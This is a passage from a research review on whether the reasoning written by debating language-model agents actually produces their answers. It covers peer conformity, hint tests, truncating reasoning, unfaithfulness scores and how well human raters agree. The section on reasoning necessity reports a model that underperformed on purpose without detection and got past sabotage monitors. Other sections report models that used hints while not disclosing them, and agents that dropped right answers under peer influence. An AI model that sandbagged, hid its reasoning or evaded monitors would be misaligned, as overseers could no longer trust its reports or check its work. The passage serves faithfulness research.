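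Some agents changed their answers only in response to arguments. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when revising alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. There were roughly twice as many opportunities to talk an agent out of a right answer as into one, so an argument for the right answer was still more likely to succeed. But an agent's switch did not reliably show which argument was better.

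In a further test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose what four peers would say. Agents' accuracy depended heavily on how many peers were right. They answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. If agents could reliably tell which answer was right, a single right peer would have helped much more.

Exchanging reasons did not make the group's final answers more accurate overall. Compared with solitary revision, it turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, while using 57% more tokens. Hao and colleagues also tried an intervention that did not use the answer key and discouraged agents from adopting their peers' answers. It suppressed both corrections and new errors, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

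### Ten copies of a small model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied the same kind of control to full debates. Ten agents, all copies of one small model, answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debates, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In another, each agent saw reasoning from unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding any argument about the question.

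The mathematics problems come from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school problems with larger, less familiar ones. The exam questions cover subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column is for a single agent and the others are for a vote of ten.

| Model and test | One agent, first answer | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
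|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen's mathematics score more than doubled after debate, but it rose slightly more when Qwen revised its answers alone. Debate did not beat revising alone in any row, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. An agent's final reasons may be causally faithful even if the debaters' arguments contributed nothing to the gains, provided that the agent worked out the answer itself when given another attempt.

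Agreement also rises when agents revise their answers alone. In mathematics, an average of 58.4% of Qwen's ten agents gave the most common answer in the first round. After three rounds the figure was 83.5% with debate and 73.0% with solitary revision, so revising alone produced more than half the rise seen with debate. On the exam questions, 87.2% of the agents already agreed before reading one another's responses, and debate raised this only to 90.1%.

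This affects how to read the paper's "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%. Bertalanič and Fortuna define the rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. In their later tests, however, they count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not it changed. For a reasoning model (one trained to think at length before answering), they report rates between 93.8% and 97.4%, although no more than 6.1% of its agents changed their answer in any round. The main figures seem to be counted the same way, since they closely follow the level of agreement. The 85.5% is for Qwen on the exam questions, where most agents agreed from the start, so it can't mean that 85.5% of them gave in to their peers.

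The right-to-wrong rate also needs a control in which agents revise alone. In mathematics, Qwen's agents abandoned a right answer 6.9% of the time in debate and 6.2% of the time when revising alone, so hardly any of this loss needs to be attributed to the influence of other agents.

Ministral's agents behaved differently in mathematics, where they abandoned right answers 70% of the time in debate but didn't move towards the majority. Agreement was 42.3% after debate, against 55.2% after solitary revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna examined the 100 cases that the group solved when its agents revised alone but not when they debated. In 56 of them, most of the agents had been right in the first round, so conforming to the majority would have given the group the right answer. Peers' messages can evidently disrupt a model's reasoning without making it conform, so we can't tell from a high rate of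 right-to-wrong flips alone whether agents conformed or their reasoning was disrupted.

### Stronger and weaker models in one group

In a group of different models, an agent might benefit from following a stronger peer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tests groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. It compares a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

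Debate lowered the scores of all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven of the ten on general knowledge and four of the ten on school mathematics. The largest fall was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. On the same questions, the group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4%. Adding one Llama agent to two copies of GPT-4o-mini made little difference on any of the tests.

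The paper attributes the drops in accuracy to strong agents deferring to weak ones, and reports that changes from right to wrong answers usually outnumbered changes from wrong to right. But strong agents start with more right answers to lose, so these counts don't show that they are more easily misled than weak agents are corrected. Accuracy also fell when the agents were all the same model, with three copies of Mistral dropping from 33.6% to 24.4% on general knowledge. The experiments had no control in which agents revised their answers alone, so some of the answers may have changed even without debate.

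One example from the paper shows how hard it is to infer why a debater changed its answer from its written response. The question asks how much more likely one is to roll a number above three on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o-mini correctly subtracts 25% from 50%. After receiving its peers' responses, it gives a second even roll a chance of only two in six, as if the first roll had removed one of the even numbers, and answers 33.33%, citing "the insights provided by the other agents".

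The paper lists this as sycophancy. But a peer may have persuaded the agent with a bad argument, in which case its new reasoning is wrong but causally faithful. Or the agent may have adopted a peer's number and then invented a step to reach it. The paper doesn't print the peers' replies, and even those might not show which happened. To measure how often the agent invents the faulty step by itself, an experimenter could show it the number 33.33 many times without any working.

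### Agents that leave a wrong majority

Cases where agents go against the majority are the best evidence that they respond to more than how many agents hold an answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* uses puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Three agents must work out each character's type from the characters' statements. They discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decides whether to revise its answer.

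Agents that began in a right majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its groups. The paper attributes this to majority pressure. But these agents had already chosen the wrong answer, so Flash-Lite may have been unable to detect its mistake. The corrections are more informative, because an agent that followed the majority would not have made them.

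Agents in a minority were also more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Pure conformity would produce the opposite pattern when the wrong agents face a correct majority, because they would adopt its answer, while agents in a right minority would abandon theirs. At least for these puzzles, agents put considerable weight on their own view.

To test whether agents follow the better argument, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of each agent's arguments from 1 to 4. When agents followed arguments rated 3 or 4, whether their own or a peer's, their final answers were correct more than 90% of the time. When they didn't, most models were correct less than 55% of the time.

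We would expect this if agents follow good reasons, but it would also happen if they didn't. In a logic puzzle, a sound argument nearly always leads to the right answer, so any agent that reaches the right answer, even by copying a vote, will appear to have followed a sound argument. The rater can also try to solve the puzzle and may give higher marks to arguments whose conclusions it accepts. Rerunning the debates with the peers' votes intact but their reasons replaced, as suggested for agent C, would help show whether agents follow good reasons.

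Individual accuracy on the four-character puzzles rose from 35% to 77% over the debate, a much larger gain than most studies find. But the study has no control in which agents revise alone, and its procedure also makes them go through the puzzle again one character at a time. Qwen's improvement in Bertalanič and Fortuna's controls shows how much a second attempt can help without peers.

Two of Bertalanič and Fortuna's results favour debate even over revising alone. A mixed team of five Llama and five Ministral agents solved 62.0% of the mathematics problems by debating and 50.0% by revising alone, while neither model reached 40% when it debated only copies of itself. On the exam questions, however, the same team scored lower by debating (48.0%) than by revising alone (54.5%).

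The other result comes from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. On the exam questions, its score rose from 86% in the first round to 90% after debate, compared with 87% after solitary revision. Its agents rarely changed their answers, but in the first round of revision 3.3% of answers went from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. The agents seem to have used their peers' responses selectively. However, the test had only 100 questions, and in mathematics debate scored slightly lower than solitary revision, 72.0% against 73.6%.

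### Saying "I agree" and changing one's mind

The studies so far infer agreement from answers. Debaters also say whether they agree, which a reader might take as a sign of persuasion. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared this stated agreement with the debaters' answers, using recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 survey questions about social and political issues. In every turn, a debater replied to a peer, labelled how far it agreed with the peer's message, and restated its own answer and reasons.

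The labels depended heavily on the tone of the instructions, which accounted for most of the apparent consensus or conflict in these transcripts. When the prompt told agents to look for common ground, they strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of messages, depending on the group. When it told them to test each position and avoid agreeing without a good reason, the range was 10% to 19%. But agents changed their answer in only about 5% of turns, and they ended the debate with their original answer in more than 92% of cases.

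That 5% understates how often agents changed their conclusions after an objection, because in most turns the peer had not objected to anything. Qian's figures imply that after a peer mildly disagreed, agents changed their conclusion about 22% of the time in groups of identical models, 18% in groups from one model family and 11% in groups from different families. Nearly all of the agents that changed had said they agreed with the objection, so their stated agreement was meaningful in these cases.

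Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose whatever message they were replying to. The share of recipients' replies that expressed strong agreement fell from 50% to 6%, but recipients changed their chosen answer only slightly more often (in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates). Opposition alone therefore had little effect on their answers, which fits the idea that agents need an objection with some substance to change them. However, each agent faced only one opponent, so this is a weak test of conformity to a group.

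In one exchange, two agents completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. The first still attacked two of the second's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The second accepted both corrections and revised what it had written about rights, but kept its answer. Since the agent could give up part of its argument without changing its answer, that part may never have contributed much to the answer.

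One of Qian's tests isolates the effect of what a peer wrote. Agents rated their own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either the peer's message or neutral filler of about the same length. When both sides had expressed mild disagreement, the average rating from Qwen3.8-27B was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the message. Ratings from another model, Inkling, hardly differed between the two. A peer's message can thus weaken an agent's support for its reasons while its answer stays the same. Since the survey questions have no correct answers, these results don't show whether the agents moved towards better reasons.

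### Making agents answer a specific argument

In an ordinary consensus debate, an agent does not have to address what any particular peer wrote. It can read the other replies, notice which answer is most common and write a fresh solution. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrueMAD, a method that adds a step to prevent this. Before each revision, every agent writes separate advice to every other agent about the recipient's reasoning. The adviser may defend a step, point out an error, fill a gap or ask a question. The recipient then revises with this advice and everyone's answers in view, but is free to ignore the advice.

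In five-round debates among four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the advice raised the accuracy of individual agents from 29.8% to 35.4% on competition mathematics, from 54.1% to 58.0% on graduate-level science and from 77.9% to 79.3% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The same general debate instructions without the individual advice raised accuracy only to 30.4%, 55.3% and 78.0%, so better prompt wording does not fully explain the improvement.

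The method also needed much more text. Four agents write twelve pieces of advice before each revision, so if each piece of advice and each answer takes one call to the model, a five-round debate takes 68 calls instead of 20. Bao and colleagues report that the method remains effective in comparisons that control for the number of calls. They found that agents engaged more with specific peers and made more revisions that corrected errors.

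Debate in which agents criticize each other's reasoning is more promising for faithfulness than debate in which they only see each other's answers. If an agent is told that it forgot to carry a digit, fixes the mistake and reaches a new answer, the record contains a plausible cause for the change. A reader can check whether the digit was wrong and whether correcting it leads to the new answer. But criticism usually reveals which answer the adviser prefers, so the recipient could ignore the details and count how many agents disagree with it. To test for this, an experimenter could keep every adviser's verdict the same but move the criticism to a step that contains no error. An agent that reads the criticism should then often keep its answer, while one that counts verdicts would switch as before.

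## Tests of whether stated reasoning produces the answer

Moving a criticism to the wrong step would show whether its content matters to the agent that reads it. Researchers already run similar tests on single models by changing what a model reads, or the reasoning it has written, and checking whether its answer changes. Some of these experiments also compare right answers with wrong ones, which bears directly on whether a correct answer indicates faithful reasoning.

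### Planting a hint

In a hint test, an experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models can fail this test. They prompted models with worked examples biased towards a certain answer. The models followed the bias but explained their answers in other ways, without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hints.

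Current reasoning models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint's influence when it changes their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. According to Young, an earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The acknowledgment rate also depends on the type of hint. Young's models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that invited them to defer to someone's opinion. Peers' votes in a debate are this kind of hint, and agent C in the veradine example followed them without acknowledging it. A professor's opinion differs from a peer's vote, so the 53.9% isn't an estimate for debaters, but it suggests that C's behaviour is common.

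These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on how one judges whether reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the opinion hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

Which text is examined matters even more, because reasoning models write a long private "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the reader. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when the thinking text acknowledged a misleading hint, the visible answer left this out 55.4% of the time. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%. Debaters and anyone auditing the transcript normally read only what the agents post. An agent may therefore note in its thinking that it is following the majority, then post an argument that doesn't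 mention this.

Hint tests usually reveal little about correct answers, because the hint often points to a wrong one. An experiment by Cornish and Rogers, summarised by Young, is an exception. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If debaters treat their peers' answers the same way, they will be less likely to admit copying a right answer than a wrong one, so their stated reasons will be less candid when they agree on a correct answer.

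### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. No readable explanation can list everything that influenced a model, so an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. They reproduced the usual result with small models, in which at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint, and then put those cases through other tests.

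One test replaced all the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. It did change in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. So some reasoning that omits the hint still helps produce the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one in a group of 16 mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90%. They take the rise with group size as a sign that the models were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 89% in groups of 16, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. The figure can only go up as the groups get larger, whatever the reason for the omissions. A user who read one response from such a model would still have only a 13% chance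 of seeing the hint mentioned. More samples also made little difference with two subtler kinds of hint, so the argument wouldn't cover those even if it were sound.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping the reasoning while holding the prompt fixed. They generated reasoning with and without the hint in the prompt, then paired each prompt with the reasoning generated from the other. The following probabilities are invented.

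| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 5% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| No hint | Written with the hint in view | 35% |

Adding the hint without changing the reasoning raises the probability from 5% to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the reasoning written under the hint's influence, but with the hint removed, raises the probability from 5% to 35%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In the real experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

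This shows that such reasoning has some effect on the answer, but not that the reasoning is honest. A model that already leans toward B may write an argument for B and then follow it, without disclosing why it leaned toward B. The swapped text may also state its conclusion ("so the answer is B"), in which case the model could be copying the conclusion and ignoring the argument. A version of the test for debate has to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the stated conclusion.

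Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they acknowledge a weakness in their method. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it flagged were false and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests using only responses that contained no hint words, and their conclusions held.

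### Cutting or altering the reasoning

The second kind of test cuts the model's reasoning short and needs no hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model reason through a question, then asked it to answer from only the first sentence of that reasoning, the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the last five probably didn't produce it.

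The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead. This change shows that the model's answer depended on its stated reasoning.

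On other questions it was not. The table shows five of the eight tests. Reliance is roughly the share of cut-off points where the model's answer differed from its final one.

| Test | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logical reasoning | 43% | 0.26 |
| General exam questions | 71% | 0.12 |
| Harder school science | 90% | 0.05 |
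| Easier school science | 96% | 0.02 |

The model relied on its reasoning most on the tests where it was most often wrong, which matters when pooling questions of different kinds. Suppose that within each of the eight tests, right and wrong answers depended equally on the reasoning. With each test given the same weight, average reliance would still be 0.12 for right answers and 0.22 for wrong ones, simply because most of the right answers come from easy tests. In such a mixture, the stated reasoning would be less likely to have produced a right answer than a wrong one.

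Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on the logic test by only one percentage point, but the model relied on its reasoning more on this test than on any other except algebra. A gain in accuracy therefore isn't a good measure of how much a model uses its reasoning.

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) restates the cutting test as a drop in log-probability, log p(a | q, r₁…rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁…rᵢ₋₁), where a is the answer, q the question and r₁ to rₙ the steps. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 90% with all its reasoning and 60% with only the first two steps. The answer stays the same, so counting changed answers would find no effect, but the drop of ln(0.9/0.6), about 0.41, shows that the later steps made the answer more likely.

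Neither version proves that the stated reasoning describes everything that went on in the model. Lanham and colleagues treat each test as a way of ruling out one kind of failure, and point out that nobody can check the stated reasoning against the model's real reasoning directly. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model may have settled on the answer early for the same reason it goes on to give.

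Reasoning that passes these tests can still contain invalid steps. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024), human readers checked 50 responses from each of six datasets for mismatches between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. On one logic dataset, 17 of the 50 responses had a mismatch, and most of those reached a right answer through wrong reasoning.

### Comparing the stated reasons with those that matter

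A third approach is to vary the facts in the question one at a time, note which facts change the answer, and compare them with the reasons in the model's explanation. In a version Zaman and Srivastava describe, the experimenter inserts words that flip the answer and then looks for them in the explanation.

In the veradine trial, an experimenter could swap the two lengths of stay, so that patients on the drug leave after seven days and those on placebo after nine. Agent A, which reads the passage, should then change its verdict to "supported". Reducing the number of patients from 412 to 400 should not change the verdict. Agent A gives the difference in length of stay as its reason, so its stated reasoning matches what changes its answer.

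Agent B answers from memory, so neither change would affect its verdict. But if the experimenter renamed the drug, B would have nothing to recall and would have to guess, while A's verdict would stay the same. Of these facts, only the drug's name affects B's verdict, which fits its stated reason that regulators withdrew veradine. The test would therefore show that B's reason is causally faithful but unrelated to the passage.

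Varying one fact at a time can miss a reason for the answer when another fact supports the same answer. If the passage reported both the median and the average stay, and both were longer on the drug, changing only one might leave the verdict unchanged. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Right and wrong answers compared directly

Unlike these experiments, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) was designed to test whether reasoning is more faithful when the answer is correct. Liu, Zhang and Lei split a response into steps and had another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, list the earlier steps that each step needs for its derivation, which they call the step's semantic support. They then measured how much the predictions of the model that wrote the response depended on that support and how much on the rest of what it had written.

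Suppose a model writes several steps about the veradine trial, and the verdict "refuted" needs only the step stating that patients on the drug stayed longer. The model gives "refuted" a probability of 50% if it sees none of its earlier steps, 80% if it sees only the supporting step, and 95% if it sees them all. Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.28 bits for the move from 50% to 80% and 0.14 bits for the move from 80% to 95%. The first part is dependence that the stated argument explains, and the second is dependence that it doesn't. The unfaithfulness score is the unexplained share:

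0.14 / (0.14 + 0.28) ≈ 0.33

They calculate this word piece by word piece, both for the final answer alone and for the response as a whole.

To check that the score detects hidden influences, the researchers gave models private information with instructions not to mention it. In one case, a model had to find the area of a circle from its equation. It gave the same valid four-step derivation each time, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that it had been given extra information. When the prompt included the answer, attributed to an expert, the final answer's score rose from almost zero to 0.125. When the prompt included an outline of the solution, the score for the whole response rose from 0.05 to 0.22.

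The comparison with correctness used four models and three sets of questions: 2,500 from MATH, 2,000 from the harder Omni-MATH-2, and 2,500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The table gives the effect size, Cliff's delta. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the probability that it has a lower one. A positive number means right answers tended to come with more faithful reasoning.

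| Questions and model | Whole response | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| MATH, Ministral-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Omni-MATH-2, Qwen3-30B | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Omni-MATH-2, Qwen3-4B | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-30B | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ministral-3-8B | −0.25 | 0.07 |
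| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | −0.03 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent association, which is fair for the table as a whole but slightly understates the mathematics results. In all six mathematics rows, the whole-response score was worse for wrong answers. The rows aren't independent, because they share questions and two of the models are closely related, but they give some support to the weak form of the inference, that a correct answer raises the probability of faithful reasoning.

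The support is slight. A delta of 0.2 means the wrong response has the higher score in 60% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relation. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and 80% of answers were right, learning that an answer was right would raise the chance from 50% to about 53% that its reasoning was in the more faithful half. On the Wikipedia questions, which most resemble a debate over supplied passages, three of the four models showed the opposite pattern.

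In every combination of model and dataset, the final answer's score was higher when the model was less certain of the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A model's uncertainty is therefore a better guide to this kind of unfaithfulness than whether its answer is correct.

Another of their measurements is consistent with Lanham's tests. In nine of the ten combinations, wrong answers depended more on the supporting steps than right answers did. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B on MATH (delta 0.53). This is probably because a model can often answer an easy question correctly without its steps, so the steps add little.

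The score can mislead in two ways. First, it only divides up the model's dependence on its earlier steps. A model that could answer from the question alone would hardly depend on those steps, so there would be almost nothing to divide, and Agent B could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its memory. Second, the score penalises double-checking. If the rise from 80% to 95% in the example came from a step that confirmed the result by a second method, the minimal support would leave that step out and the score would count its influence as unfaithful.

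Choosing a different model to list the supports made little difference. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced much the same lists as DeepSeek, and using Terra's lists hardly changed the MATH results for Qwen3-30B.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on their own responses, keeping only those with correct answers. If correct answers tended to come with much more faithful reasoning, this selection should have made the models more faithful. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but unfaithfulness also rose, from 0.173 to 0.198. Unfaithfulness stayed about the same in three other settings. In the remaining setting, a small Ministral model on the Wikipedia questions, it fell from 0.274 to 0.220, although accuracy didn't improve.

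### When the model can't do without reasoning

The main reply to these findings is that they come largely from questions a model could answer without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, a model struggles to hide what it is doing from someone who reads that reasoning.

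Lanham and colleagues asked models of different sizes to add between two and 16 numbers. The written working changed the answer more often when there were more numbers, and less often when the model was larger, since a larger model can do more of the sum without writing. So whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, and later models may not need written steps for questions that are hard today.

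OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, fits this pattern. OpenAI states that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading Astra's chain of thought than by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

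OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Failing to find hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none, but Emmons and colleagues make the same inference. That inference could stop holding if models did more of their computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra has a looped design, and several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

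The argument from necessity is weaker for consensus debate than for a single model. On a hard question, an agent has to reason in the first round. By the second round, it can see its peers' answers and get a correct answer by copying one, which removes the need to reason that was supposed to keep its reasoning faithful. Also, the reasoning an agent needs to solve the problem happens in its private thinking. It can write the argument it posts to its peers afterwards, when its answer no longer depends on that argument.

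### Swapping a peer's argument

Lanham and colleagues expected their tests to apply to debate, because a debating model also writes text and then conditions on it. It conditions on other agents' text too, so the experimenter can alter a peer's message as well as the model's own reasoning.

Suppose agent C has answered "supported" and is about to read that its peers say "refuted", along with A's argument that patients on the drug stayed two days longer. C switches to "refuted" in 10% of reruns when it revises alone, and in 80% when it reads the peers' messages. At least three kinds of agent would behave like this. One follows votes, another is persuaded by a relevant argument without checking its facts, and a third checks what its peers write against the passage and switches if the passage supports it. The table gives invented, idealised switching rates for each kind of agent when the experimenter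 changes one thing at a time.

| What C reads | Follows votes | Persuaded by the argument | Checks the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, peers' verdict, A's argument | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Passage, peers' verdict, irrelevant argument | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Passage, A's argument, no verdict | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Peers' verdict, A's argument, no passage | 80% | 80% | 10% |

Each kind of agent fails to switch in a different row. In the original debate, all three may write the same sentence about the two extra days. That sentence is faithful for the second and third agents, because that fact made them switch, but not for the first, which would also have switched after reading that the trial enrolled 412 people. Real agents will be mixtures of these three kinds. The drop in switching between the first two rows estimates how much the argument contributed with the verdict held fixed, much as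 Zaman and Srivastava held the prompt fixed and swapped the reasoning.

If the replacement argument is obvious nonsense, C may discount the peer's verdict, and the switching rate will fall even if C never weighs arguments. A better replacement is a fluent but flawed argument for the same verdict, as long and as confident in tone as the original. If C switches as readily for the flawed argument as for the sound one, it either follows votes, finds its own reasons, or can't tell good arguments from bad. The last row helps to separate the second explanation from the other two.

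Removing the verdict from a good argument is difficult because readers can usually infer it from what remains. If the argument says that patients on veradine stayed two days longer, even an agent that only counts votes can tell which verdict the writer favours. The experimenter can measure this leak by asking a separate model to guess the verdict from the argument without the passage. The cleanest cases are those where the model guesses poorly but the passage and argument together determine the verdict.

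Removing the passage also tests the other two agents. B would still answer "refuted", because it never used the passage. But A might answer "refuted" too, if it also recalls that regulators withdrew the drug and relies on that when it has no passage to read. This would not mean that its original reason was unfaithful. Reversing the two lengths of stay avoids this problem, because A should then change its verdict and B should not.

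Three of the debate experiments in the previous section come close to this design, but none held a peer's answer fixed while replacing its argument with another. Hao and colleagues removed the arguments, which leaves open whether a bad argument would have worked as well as a good one. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' whole messages, as did Qian.

To learn what agreement on a correct answer reveals, researchers would have to run the swap on debates that ended in such agreement and on debates that did not, then compare how much the arguments mattered in each group. They would also need many reruns, because distinguishing a switching rate of 80% from one of 70% takes roughly 300 runs per condition. Even then, the result would describe how an agent tends to behave with that question, not what happened in the particular debate a user read.

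## How well people and models rate debate reasoning

Swapping arguments takes hundreds of reruns, so anyone who wants to judge the reasons in a single debate will usually read them or have a model read them. Researchers also need these judgments to check automatic metrics like the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS). Both uses depend on different readers judging the same text similarly.

### Agreement beyond chance

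Suppose two raters read the same 100 explanations and each call 90 of them faithful. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 explanations. Both would call about 81 faithful (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and about one unfaithful (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). Agreement of 82% would therefore be no evidence that they had noticed the same things.

Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that raters achieve beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

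κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 92 explanations, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups.

Kappa measures how consistent raters are, not whether they are right. In the veradine example, three raters could all call agent C's reason faithful because the passage supports it, and all be wrong about why C changed its answer.

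### Shin's rating study

Shin asked people to read models' reasoning next to the evidence, rate its faithfulness from 1 to 5, and say whether it contained an unsupported claim. Ten raters each judged 30 items from FEVER in Korean, and three each judged 200 items from SciFact in English. Two people were in both groups.

On the five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa was at most 0.018 in either group. In the English group, pairs of raters gave the same score 22.2% of the time, and chance would produce 21.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.222 − 0.217)/(1 − 0.217), or about 0.006. All three raters gave the same score to only 4.5% of the items, also about what chance would produce.

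But Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as the same level of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. The English raters' scores were three or more points apart on 25% of the items. If they had drawn scores at random from a distribution with the same 21.7% chance of a match, the gap would have been that large on at least a third of the items. So their scores seem to have been closer together than chance would produce, even though they rarely matched exactly. Shin's methods include a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, but the preprint doesn't report its value.

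The same three people agreed much more on the yes-or-no question. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs ranged from 0.146 to 0.583, compared with −0.012 to 0.028 on the five-point scale. The best pair agreed on about 79% of the items, compared with 50% expected by chance. This comparison is more informative than most because the same people rated the same texts and only the question differed.

In the Korean group, agreement on the yes-or-no question was also near zero. One rater, H, reported an unsupported claim in every item. Kappa between H and anyone else has to be zero, because observed agreement equals chance agreement when one rater always gives the same answer. H's ratings don't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa was negative for eight of the 28 pairs among the eight people who rated only in Korean.

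### The two raters who did both

Shin puts most weight on the two people who rated in both languages.

| Rater | Mean score, Korean | Mean score, English | Reported an unsupported claim, Korean | Reported an unsupported claim, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.97 | 2.77 | 100% | 72% |
| L | 4.68 | 3.28 | 5% | 52.5% |

H's average changed by 0.8 points and L's by 1.4. Shin concludes that human ratings are too unstable to calibrate a metric against, because the same person applying the same rubric can reach very different judgements.

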